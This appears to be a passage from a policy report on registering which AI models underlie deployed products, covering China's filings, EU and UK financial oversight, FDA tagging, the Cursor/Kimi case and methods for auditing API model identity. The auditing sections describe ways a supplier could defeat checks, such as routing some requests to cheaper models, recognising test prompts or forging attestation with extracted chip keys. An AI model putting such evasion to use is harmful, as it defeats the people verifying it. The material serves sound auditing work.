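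India has since come to doubt that existing law is enough. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February 2026, still held that current laws could address many AI risks, but acknowledged that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that regulators need to see into the AI value chain. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Later that month he said AI's risks now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports. The consultation paper is late, and the ministry blames developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

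### What a light register would cost

Supporters of registration can answer many of these objections by proposing that companies submit very little information. A deployer might give only its name and contact details, the product, the underlying model and whether it has modified that model. Officials would search the register when a model turned out to have a serious flaw, so they wouldn't have to read thousands of entries.

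Neither side has offered much evidence on cost. Williams and colleagues reason from the general pattern that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones, and they list the economic effects as a subject for future research. Ball and Ramakrishnan infer the burden of HB 1709 from its wording, and India's start-ups were making a prediction.

Laws already in force don't provide a close comparison either. China's local registration can take months, but it requires test questions and working accounts as well as the model's name. The EU's database has a short form, but the rules that decide who must fill it in don't apply yet. New York's disclosure statement will cover only the largest developers.

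The first entry should take a company like Ask Elly's supplier very little time, since it knows which model it downloaded. Keeping the entry correct could be more work. Some products use several models at once or switch to a cheaper one from week to week, and a company that bought its chatbot from a vendor may have to press the vendor to say which model it uses. Yearly updates would take less work than updates after every change, but the register would often be out of date.

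Sceptics can also object that a light register may turn into a licensing scheme, since American pesticide registration and China's full filing both work as licences. A legislature could protect companies by denying officials the power to refuse or remove entries, but only until a later legislature changed that provision.

Record-keeping would cost even less. EU food law requires each business to know whom it bought from and whom it sold to, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers might similarly record which model they started from and how they changed it. The supplier would then send nothing to the government unless asked, and the energy regulator could find out which model Ask Elly runs on by sending one letter. But officials still could not trace a faulty model to every product built on its downloaded weights.

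## What registers have shown regulators

Some regulators already ask companies about the technology their products are built on. China's AI registers are the most direct test of whether the answers are useful. Financial supervision in the EU and the UK is another test, because supervisors there have learned a good deal about technology suppliers from banks and insurers.

### China's totals

At the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services in China had completed a full filing, and 105 products that call a filed model had completed a lighter registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 filings and 955 registrations.

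| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

For most of this time, filings grew faster than registrations. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* shows new filings and new registrations almost level in early 2026. Filings were well ahead again in May and June, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) shows new registrations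 outnumbering new filings for the first time in July and August. In the latest notice from 国家网信办 (the CAC), there were about five new registrations for every three new filings.

New filings reached their highest two-month figure of the year in September and October, but registrations grew much faster and overtook them. This may be because more companies now build on existing models and fewer train or adapt their own, although new filings didn't fall.

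Some of that growth may come from older products registering late, during the enforcement campaign that began in April 2026. A chatbot that had been online unregistered for a year counts toward the total just as a new one does. Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that officials usually take two to three months to review a product that uses someone else's model, so many of the registrations completed in September and October would have begun in the summer, during the campaign.

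The number of filings doesn't show how many foundation models China has either. Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant received a full filing in 2025, although it uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Ask Elly, which runs on a fine-tuned copy of a downloaded model, would probably be among the filings too. Some of the 1,245 filings, like all 955 registrations, are therefore for products built on another company's model.

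The size of the local AI industry may not explain why registration totals differ between local offices. Shanghai had completed 264 registrations by 9 November 2026, according to *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) by the news outlet Jiemian (界面). That is more than a quarter of the national total. Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, had completed 108 by 20 October, National Business Daily reported. But in April 2025 Guangdong was ahead of Shanghai, by 735 entries to 616, in a count that combined the CAC's older register of algorithms with its newer one for generative AI. The two offices may be applying the rules differently, or companies may have stronger reasons to register in Shanghai.

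### What researchers found in the entries

The April 2025 count comes from *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, for which the consultancy Trivium China collected the published entries in one spreadsheet. It found 3,739 entries, 3,234 from the older register and 505 from the newer one. The 505 must include product registrations as well as full filings, because *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (MLex, 2025) reports that there were still only 439 full filings at the end of June.

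The entries named 2,353 different companies. Trivium China estimated that these were about 2,000 separate businesses, because many are subsidiaries of the same group. About 650 businesses offered tools to other companies through an API and had 1,104 entries in total. Trivium China considered these businesses the most likely to be doing advanced development. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how good a company's models are.

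Trivium China used DeepSeek's model to sort the entries by industry, then checked a sample of 500 and found the results good but imperfect. More than half of the tools were general-purpose or produced sound and images. Education had 222 entries and health had 203. Thirteen foreign multinationals had 19 entries between them, including IKEA's shopping assistant and a GE Healthcare tool that answers questions about equipment manuals.

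A sector regulator such as a health ministry could use a list like this to see which companies offer medical chatbots and contact them. But the published entries don't record which model a company started from. Trivium China suspected that most of the 971 entries containing the phrase "large model" described lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, but it couldn't confirm this from the list.

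Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, later analysed more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025, partly using Trivium China's data. Private companies dominated the development and deployment of models. Five provinces and cities accounted for more than 80% of the activity. State bodies mostly used AI for narrow tasks. For example, the records included seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals.

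Qian also found two surges after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The number of newly deployed products rose about three months later, and the number of newly developed models rose about six months later. Allowing for review time, the timing fits press reports of companies rushing to build on DeepSeek. But Qian had to use dates and news coverage to link the first surge to DeepSeek. If the public entries had named the underlying model, anyone could have counted the products that used it.

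Subsidies make the totals harder to interpret. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, the developer MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model. For rewards this large, a company might file a model that it hardly intends to sell, or open an office in the district that pays best. Rewards get companies to register without inspectors, but they also add entries that provide little information about which AI products people use.

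### Counting the products built on one model

Suppose that researchers find a serious flaw in a popular Chinese model and officials want a list of every product built on it. The published register would be little help. Trivium China's spreadsheet contains everything the CAC had released about each entry by April 2025:

- its number and approval date
- the names of the tool and its owner
- the province
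- a very brief description, where there was one
- whether the tool is for businesses or consumers
- for consumer tools, the app or website that contains it

None of these fields records the name of the underlying model, so officials could find the hospital chatbots but could not tell which used the flawed model.

Chinese officials should be able to use local offices' files to list the products that directly call any filed model, at least as the applicants described them, because companies identify the model when they apply for registration. The CAC's notices give national totals of filings and registrations but no breakdown by model. An outsider could try to compile one by visiting all 955 products, since each must display the name of its model, but would have to start again whenever products changed models.

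Peking University's form for campus AI projects shows that a useful register needs only a few questions. Applicants identify the original model and say whether they use it under a commercial agreement or a free open-source licence. They also state whether the project runs on campus servers, a Chinese cloud or a foreign one, and whether they expect fewer than 100 users or more than 1,000. The form covers even projects that only one department uses. With the answers in a spreadsheet, an administrator could sort them by model and find every affected project within minutes.

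Records like these would be especially valuable for open-weight models. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that nobody has complete data on how widely such models have spread. Researchers instead count downloads and the modified versions that others publish, but a single download might serve a million customers or never be used. A deployer's entry would at least connect the model to a product and a company that officials can contact.

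The public also sees much less than applicants submit. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, studied the user manual of China's first algorithm register. Companies had to list their data sets and assess the security of their own algorithms, but the public entries showed neither. The Carnegie Endowment also found that registration apparently didn't give the government direct access to companies' code, although some observers had assumed it did. For these older algorithm filings, companies must still publicly describe an algorithm's basic principles, operation, uses and purpose, according to the Guangzhou guide. The documents for the newer procedures, such as details of the training data and the test questions, go only to officials.

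The published lists also leave out refused applications, and an outside estimate doesn't show how many there were. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them had completed filing. But Bit Wise points out that academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Other unfiled models could have been rejected, still under review or never submitted.

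### How banks' contracts revealed Europe's critical suppliers

In EU finance, supervisors have already used customers' records to decide which technology suppliers to oversee. They were worried about failures and cyberattacks at suppliers that many banks share, and AI was only a small part of that. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. To identify those suppliers, they started with the customers:

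1. Banks, insurers and other financial firms each compiled a register of their contracts for technology services. They recorded who supplied each service, what type of service it was and which part of the business depended on it. For the most important functions, they also recorded how hard the supplier would be to replace and which subcontractors the service relied on.
2. The firms sent their registers to national supervisors, who had until 30 April 2025 to pass them to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets.
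3. The authorities combined the registers. For each supplier, they considered how many firms relied on it, how important those firms were, whether it supported critical functions and how easily its customers could switch.
4. They notified the suppliers they considered critical, which had six weeks to object.
5. On 18 November 2025 the authorities published their first list, with 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg.

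The authorities produced this list by putting all the registers together, which took them less than seven months. No single bank could have produced it, because each knows only its own suppliers. Even the suppliers might not know which of a bank's functions depend on them.

The work depended on the firms filling in a detailed form consistently. For instance, they had to give suppliers' official identification codes so that one company wouldn't appear under several spellings of its name. In a voluntary trial in 2024, only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed all 116 automatic checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. A register of AI models would need similar codes, because model names are even less consistent than company names.

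Each designated supplier now has one of the three EU authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can impose daily penalties on a supplier that won't cooperate. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can as a last resort order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. EU firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. These last two rules, like China's filed-model rule, put pressure on a supplier through its customers. Unlike China, the EU first found out which suppliers mattered and then gave those few extra duties.

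DORA's registers are much less informative about foundation models, because they record companies and services. Suppose one bank calls a model through Amazon Bedrock, a second calls the same model through another cloud company, and a third runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The first two banks would appear to rely on different suppliers, although a flaw in the shared model would affect both. The model's developer might be listed as a subcontractor, but only if the service supports an important function. The third bank has no contract with its model's developer and might record nothing about the model. The registers' standard list of service types also has no category for AI models.

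The first list of critical suppliers didn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. European banks may still have depended on these developers' models through companies that are on the list. Google and Microsoft are on it and also develop models, but the list doesn't show whether banks use those models.

Adding the name and version of the model to each relevant contract would fix much of this. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposed something similar when the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, consulted on how financial firms should adopt AI. AIUC's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* suggests that firms and authorities track how many institutions or business lines share the same model, AI agent platform or data source. They would combine these figures with others,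 such as how much money an agent can move and how long staff would need to detect and reverse its mistakes. AIUC has its own standard for AI agents, so it may benefit commercially if regulators demand more evidence. But the Board's draft had already recognised that common suppliers could make many firms fail in the same way, and counting shared models is a sensible way to measure that risk.

### The UK's survey and its critical third parties

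In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 financial firms about AI models and found that three quarters already used AI. Outside suppliers had provided about a third of the AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. Foundation models accounted for 17% of all applications.

The survey also measured how much firms depended on a few suppliers. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of the answers, up from 18% in 2022. For cloud computing, the top three accounted for 73%. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because someone else had developed the model.

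This survey is the clearest of these records on models, and it cost firms far less than DORA's registers. But 118 firms are a small part of UK finance, and the 44% reflects how often firms named a supplier, not how heavily they relied on it. A firm that used a model to summarise meetings could count as much as one that used it to approve loans. The published results also don't name the three suppliers or their customers, so if one of the three withdrew a model, a supervisor couldn't use the results to decide which banks to call.

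The UK has a regime for overseeing critical third parties, which are suppliers that many financial firms share. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the FCA can then set rules for the services the supplier provides to financial firms, including requirements for testing and incident reporting. Their rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated suppliers, so they bind no supplier until the Treasury designates one.

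In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury still hadn't designated any companies, and it called for the most important AI and cloud companies to be designated by the end of the year. The regulators had already known about the growing concentration among model suppliers for more than a year. In December 2024 they had proposed that firms submit a structured register of their important outside suppliers, much as EU firms do.

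The comparison with the EU suggests that a register helps most when the law sets out what officials must do with it. DORA specified which criteria the authorities had to apply and required them to publish a list. The UK survey produced a striking figure about models, but no one had to act on it.

### Tagging medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In 2025 it said it would explore ways to identify and tag devices that incorporate foundation models, including large language models, to help doctors, patients and companies recognise these devices. It gave no date or method.

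A tag would fill a gap in the list, which gives a device's name, maker, FDA decision date and medical speciality. A doctor can't tell from these whether the software uses a narrow image classifier or a general-purpose language model, and the two can fail in different ways. Either might miss a tumour, but a language model might also invent a finding that nobody asked about.

But the tag described in the plan would show only that a device uses a foundation model, not which one. If ten devices had the tag, a hospital couldn't tell whether they used ten models or one. The FDA could find out more because it examines a device before authorising it and can ask the maker what is inside. US law also requires makers of many internet-connected devices to give the FDA a list of their software components, including open-source ones. Adding the exact model and version to that list would let the FDA trace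 a flaw across devices, even if the public saw only the tag.

Medical device makers would probably find this easier than most deployers. They already keep records on their suppliers, and many product changes need a new FDA review, so they can't casually switch models. An electricity supplier that runs a billing chatbot has no comparable records to add the information to.

### Versions, capabilities and training data

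Records from customers show dependence well because customers know whom they pay and what would stop working if a service failed. Customers usually know much less about what a model can do or how its developer trained it. A bank can report that its fraud team relies on a certain model without knowing whether it could help someone write malware.

A regulator may learn little about a model's capabilities even from its correct name. Qian found that China's registers generally list families of models and omit new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 was the model that set off the rush of early 2025. Developers released many improved models that year while their new filings slowed. A regulator who judged progress by new entries would have thought the leading companies were doing less, when they were competing hard to improve the models they had already filed.

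A customer may not notice when a developer updates a model behind an API, because the product's name and launch number can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Sabio advises companies to check that the filing covers the exact version they buy, and to reassess the product when the model changes. That puts the burden on the company least able to examine the new version. Requiring developers to announce updates would be more reliable, and officials could then use the register to see which customers needed the warning.

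Chinese officials learn about training mainly from developers that file their own models. When a deployer registers a product that calls a filed model, the registration mostly covers the product's own data. It also shows officials where the model is used.

Information about the model alone would also be incomplete. As AIUC argues, testing only the foundation model can't show whether a bank properly controls an AI agent built on it. The agent's risks also depend on which accounts it can reach, how much it can spend and when a person must approve its actions. The bank can provide these details, but the model's developer usually can't.

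A regulator could use deployers' answers to decide which developers to question first. If a register showed that 40 banks relied on one model and two relied on another, the regulator would have reason to start with the first model's developer, even if both developers had published equally reassuring test results. But a model with very dangerous capabilities and hardly any customers would come near the bottom of a list sorted by dependence, so regulators would need the developer's own disclosures to find it.

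## Whether companies name the right model, and how to check

A register of the models that products are built on is only as accurate as the answers companies give. Some companies have reasons not to name their model, and others don't know which one they are using. The best-documented case of a company omitting the name is a coding product from March 2026, and the omission became known only because of a technical mistake.

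### How an outsider identified Cursor's model

Cursor is an AI tool for writing and editing software. On 19 March 2026 its maker, Anysphere, then an independent San Francisco company but since bought by SpaceX, released a model called Composer 2 and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". Anysphere said it had further trained "a base model" but didn't say which one.

A developer who posts online as Fynn identified the underlying model within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an app and the internet and displays what passes through. In one outgoing request, the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model released in January by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Cursor had blocked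 this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it quickly did so again.

Anysphere confirmed the finding the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", while a vice-president, Lee Robinson, stressed that most of the computing behind Composer 2 was Cursor's own. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had at first given the credit the licence required. It also suggested two motives for not mentioning Kimi: investors valued Anysphere at $29.3 billion as an AI research company, and many business customers were wary of Chinese technology.

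Fynn's proxy would have shown nothing of interest if Anysphere had given the model a less descriptive internal name, and a regulator can't rely on companies choosing descriptive names. But Anysphere never had to lie, because nobody with any authority had asked it what the base model was. A compulsory form with a box for the base model would have forced it to either name Kimi or make a false statement to the government, which Fireworks AI could have contradicted.

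### What two House committees asked

On 29 April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives opened a joint inquiry into companies that build on Chinese models. In a letter to Anysphere, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) noted that Cursor had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers, and that the tool may read their security designs and trade secrets. They asked for documents by 13 May and a briefing by 20 May. The requests covered:

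- any dealings with Chinese companies
- how Anysphere had chosen Kimi K2.5, which alternatives it had considered, and what its staff and directors had said about whether and when to disclose the model's origin
- every route that customers' code takes, with the owner and location of each server
- security tests of any Chinese model in its products, or the reasons for not doing any
- contracts with hosts and other companies that handle customers' data
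- any steps to tell customers, while a model is processing their data, which model it is and which country it comes from

The last request goes further than any register described so far, because it would have companies update the name as soon as the model in use changes.

The other letter went to Airbnb, which had openly used Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the committees quoted those words to the company, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Other companies may have decided it is safer to say nothing about their models. A register would also give companies a reason to stay silent if it were used to embarrass those listed in it.

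Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that neither company immediately answered questions from the press. By the end of July, the committees had described their discussions with both companies as productive and had sent a similar letter to the delivery company DoorDash, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

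All three companies eventually supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they disclosed. Airbnb ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powered an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought it could replace most of them almost immediately, but one was so embedded in a larger system that replacing it could take six months.

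These answers suggest that large companies can name their models in detail when someone with authority asks. They also show that DoorDash would need a form with space for more than one model. A spending threshold like DoorDash's $5,000 would keep its entry manageable, though companies can also use cheap models for sensitive work.

The final report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee concluded in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. It also found that much of this use is hard to track, since a company can rename a downloaded model and put it into other products. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so an official checking their payments would not have found one. The committees learned this by spending seven months on three companies, a method that would be impractical for checking thousands.

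### Proposals to make companies name their models

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

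The Trump administration has discussed a narrower rule that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Officials hoped this would, without new restrictions, discourage companies from using them, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb responded that it runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved American hosts.

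A rule that covers only Chinese models would be of little use for tracing flaws, because a bank that runs a faulty American model would not have to post anything. Someone would also have to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese. Thomson Reuters, for example, told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained".

Some bills in Congress would apply regardless of where a model was developed. H.R. 8094, introduced a week after Composer 2 was released, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about their training data, safety tests and known risks. A company whose model builds on a covered one would have to link to the original's disclosures, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Such a link would have identified Kimi if the law had covered it. Legisletter's page on the bill, *AI Foundation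 Model Transparency Act of 2026*, lists the threshold for coverage as 10 million monthly users, which is hard to apply to open weights because nobody counts the users of every copy. The latest action listed there is the bill's referral to a committee in March.

In September four senators from both parties proposed that the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Another bill that month would publicise the risks of Chinese open models and promote American ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

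### What companies publish without being forced

Officials could check a deployer's answer against public information if developers published where people use their models, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the index had changed some questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Use after release was among the subjects developers disclosed least about, along with training data and training compute.

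The products themselves are somewhat easier to trace. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, based on public information and correspondence with their makers. Almost all the agents not made by leading developers or Chinese companies depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But, as in China's registers, a family name doesn't identify the version. In addition, 25 of the 30 makers published no results from their own safety tests. An official could often learn from public sources which model family an agent uses, but seldom whether a flaw in one version affects it.

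### Three ways an entry can be wrong

Anysphere knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi but left out the name, so its customers may not have known. If a bank's supervisor had asked in March 2026 which model the bank's programmers were using, the bank could honestly have answered "Composer 2", and the supervisor would have learned nothing about Kimi.

A deployer can also name the wrong model because its supplier has switched models. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by sending some requests to a smaller one, or by quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. The deployer would still pay for the model named in the contract and enter that name in the register.

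An entry can also go out of date when a developer updates the model behind an API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Both versions were called GPT-4, but accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

A penalty for false statements mainly deters deliberate concealment. To detect an unannounced switch or update, someone has to examine the model. Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't work, because models often answer incorrectly. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

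### Comparing an API's answers with a reference model

Most models generate text partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer a question differently. But over many answers, each model has its own pattern. When prompted for a number from 1 to 10, one model might return 7 in 60% of its answers and another in 30%. A tester can collect many answers from an API and from a copy of the model known to be genuine, then use statistics to judge whether both sets came from the same source.

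Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out this method in *Model Equality Testing*. Their best test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

gap = (average similarity among the API's answers) + (average similarity among the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the models are the same, the three averages are about equal and the gap is close to zero. To decide whether a gap is too large to be due to chance, a tester can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, measure the gap again, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a gap as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, the tester will still wrongly conclude that they differ about 5% of the time.

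Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for example by quantising or fine-tuning them. With an average of only 10 answers per question, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. They then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights.

A third of these services were supplying something measurably different from the model they named. That doesn't prove fraud, since a host may have quantised the model or used different software settings in good faith.

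The tester needs a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough computing power can run the published weights of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the tester has to rely on the developer's own API. Officials would also need direct access to the model underneath the company's product, similar to the unmoderated test accounts that companies provide for China's full filing. Ask Elly, for example, has its own instructions and filters, so its answers would differ from the reference even if the electricity supplier had reported its model correctly.

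A dishonest supplier can make detection harder by sending only a random share of requests to a cheaper model, which dilutes the evidence, or by recognising standard test questions and answering those with the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods against such suppliers. Tests based only on the answers' text struggled with these tactics and with quantised models. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word works better, but many APIs don't reveal them.

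*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder for suppliers to recognise because it doesn't repeat questions. The tester sends the API many ordinary questions, once each, and has the reference model answer each question many times. The tester then scores all the answers to a question and notes where the API's answer ranks among the reference answers. If the models are the same, the API's answers should rank high, low and in the middle equally often. If the ranks bunch together, the models probably differ. The tester has to do much more computing with this method.

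These tests check a claim about one particular model. A tester who doesn't know which model to check for can instead ask questions that different models tend to answer differently. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a tool that does this, *LLMmap*, which distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after as few as eight exchanges. It needs only a chat window, so the energy regulator's staff could try it on Ask Elly without the supplier's help. But they would learn little from a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything except bills, and a heavily fine-tuned model might not resemble any of the models the tool was trained to recognise.

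Such tools have found problems at resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), examined unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. The team found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers and audited three closely. About 46% of the identity tests failed. Resellers that evade regional restrictions are probably less honest than ordinary cloud companies, so this rate is weak evidence about the wider market. But the researchers who relied on these resellers had presumably named their models in good faith.

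Officials can detect changes over time without a reference model. They could save an API's answers on the day a company registers, ask the same questions six months later, and compare the two sets. A large difference would show that something had changed, and they could then ask the company what it was.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Officials would have needed to know whether Composer 2 came from Kimi, and comparing the two models' answers would not have shown them. Cursor had trained Kimi so much further to make Composer 2 that the two would have answered differently, and the test would have classed them as different models.

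A model's weights usually contain evidence of which model it was built from. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning normally changes the original weights only a little.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle them, with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, the first should match the second no better than shuffled copies of the first do. If the original matches far better than nearly all the copies, the two models probably share an ancestor. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair.

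A company could defeat this version by shuffling the units before anyone checks. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches units that respond alike. It still worked after such changes, and even after someone had retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first version, it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate.

Both tests require the weights of both models. Officials could have downloaded Kimi's, but would have had to get Composer 2's from Anysphere or its host. The tests also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model starts from its own random weights. The House committees accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the tests couldn't settle that accusation.

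*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a way to check whether one model derives from another without access to the weights. The method gives a suspected descendant and its suspected parent the same prompts, counts how often both produce the same next word, and compares that figure with the agreement between the suspected descendant and unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. However, the largest of these models had about 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion. Heavy further training would also make the parent harder to recognise.

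The original developer can help identify a model's parent if it has kept a record of the order of its training data. Models tend to memorize text from late in their training better than text from the beginning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), uses this to look for traces of the parent's training order in a suspected descendant. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. The tester needs the parent's training data in its original order, which few commercial developers would share, and a way to estimate the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to that text.

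### Signed records of a model's identity

Software companies already have a simpler way to identify a file. A program reduces the file to a short string of characters called a hash, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from that developer and that nobody has altered it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models.

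This check makes practically no errors on exact copies. But fine-tuning or quantising a model changes every hash, so a company that modifies a model has to sign a new record and state which model it started from. Anysphere could have signed such a record for Composer 2 and left out Kimi. The signature would have proved who made the statement, which helps a prosecutor later, but it would not have proved that the statement was complete. A bill of materials can be incomplete in the same way.

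A signed file also doesn't prove that the host is using that file to serve customers. Some newer chips can provide evidence that it is, through remote attestation. The chip runs the model in a sealed area of memory, hashes the software and weights loaded there, and signs the result with a key built in by the manufacturer. A customer or regulator can then check that the hash matches the one in the register. This would catch a host that secretly switched models or quantised one, without officials needing to see the weights.

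The host must have suitable chips and agree to set them up this way. It also has physical possession of the machine, which could let a determined host cheat. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A dishonest host could use those keys to forge the evidence. Most cloud companies would have far more to lose than to gain from this, but a small reseller might not.

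### Choosing which entries to check

Statistical tests of every entry would flag many honest companies. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, testing China's 955 registered products would wrongly flag about 48 even if every entry were correct. Officials could set a stricter rate, but they would then miss more real mismatches unless they collected more answers from each product. A better approach is to treat a first mismatch as a reason to test again and ask the company about it.

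The regulator may settle the matter faster with the questions than with the statistics. The supplier behind Ask Elly has the downloaded file, so it can give the energy regulator a hash of the original and a copy of its fine-tuned weights. The regulator can then have an expert run a descent test. If the supplier had bought the chatbot from a vendor that calls a model through an API, it would have neither the hash nor the weights to give. The regulator would need the vendor's contract with its own supplier and the host's records of which model it ran, and may have no legal power to demand either.

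## When a modified model counts as a new one

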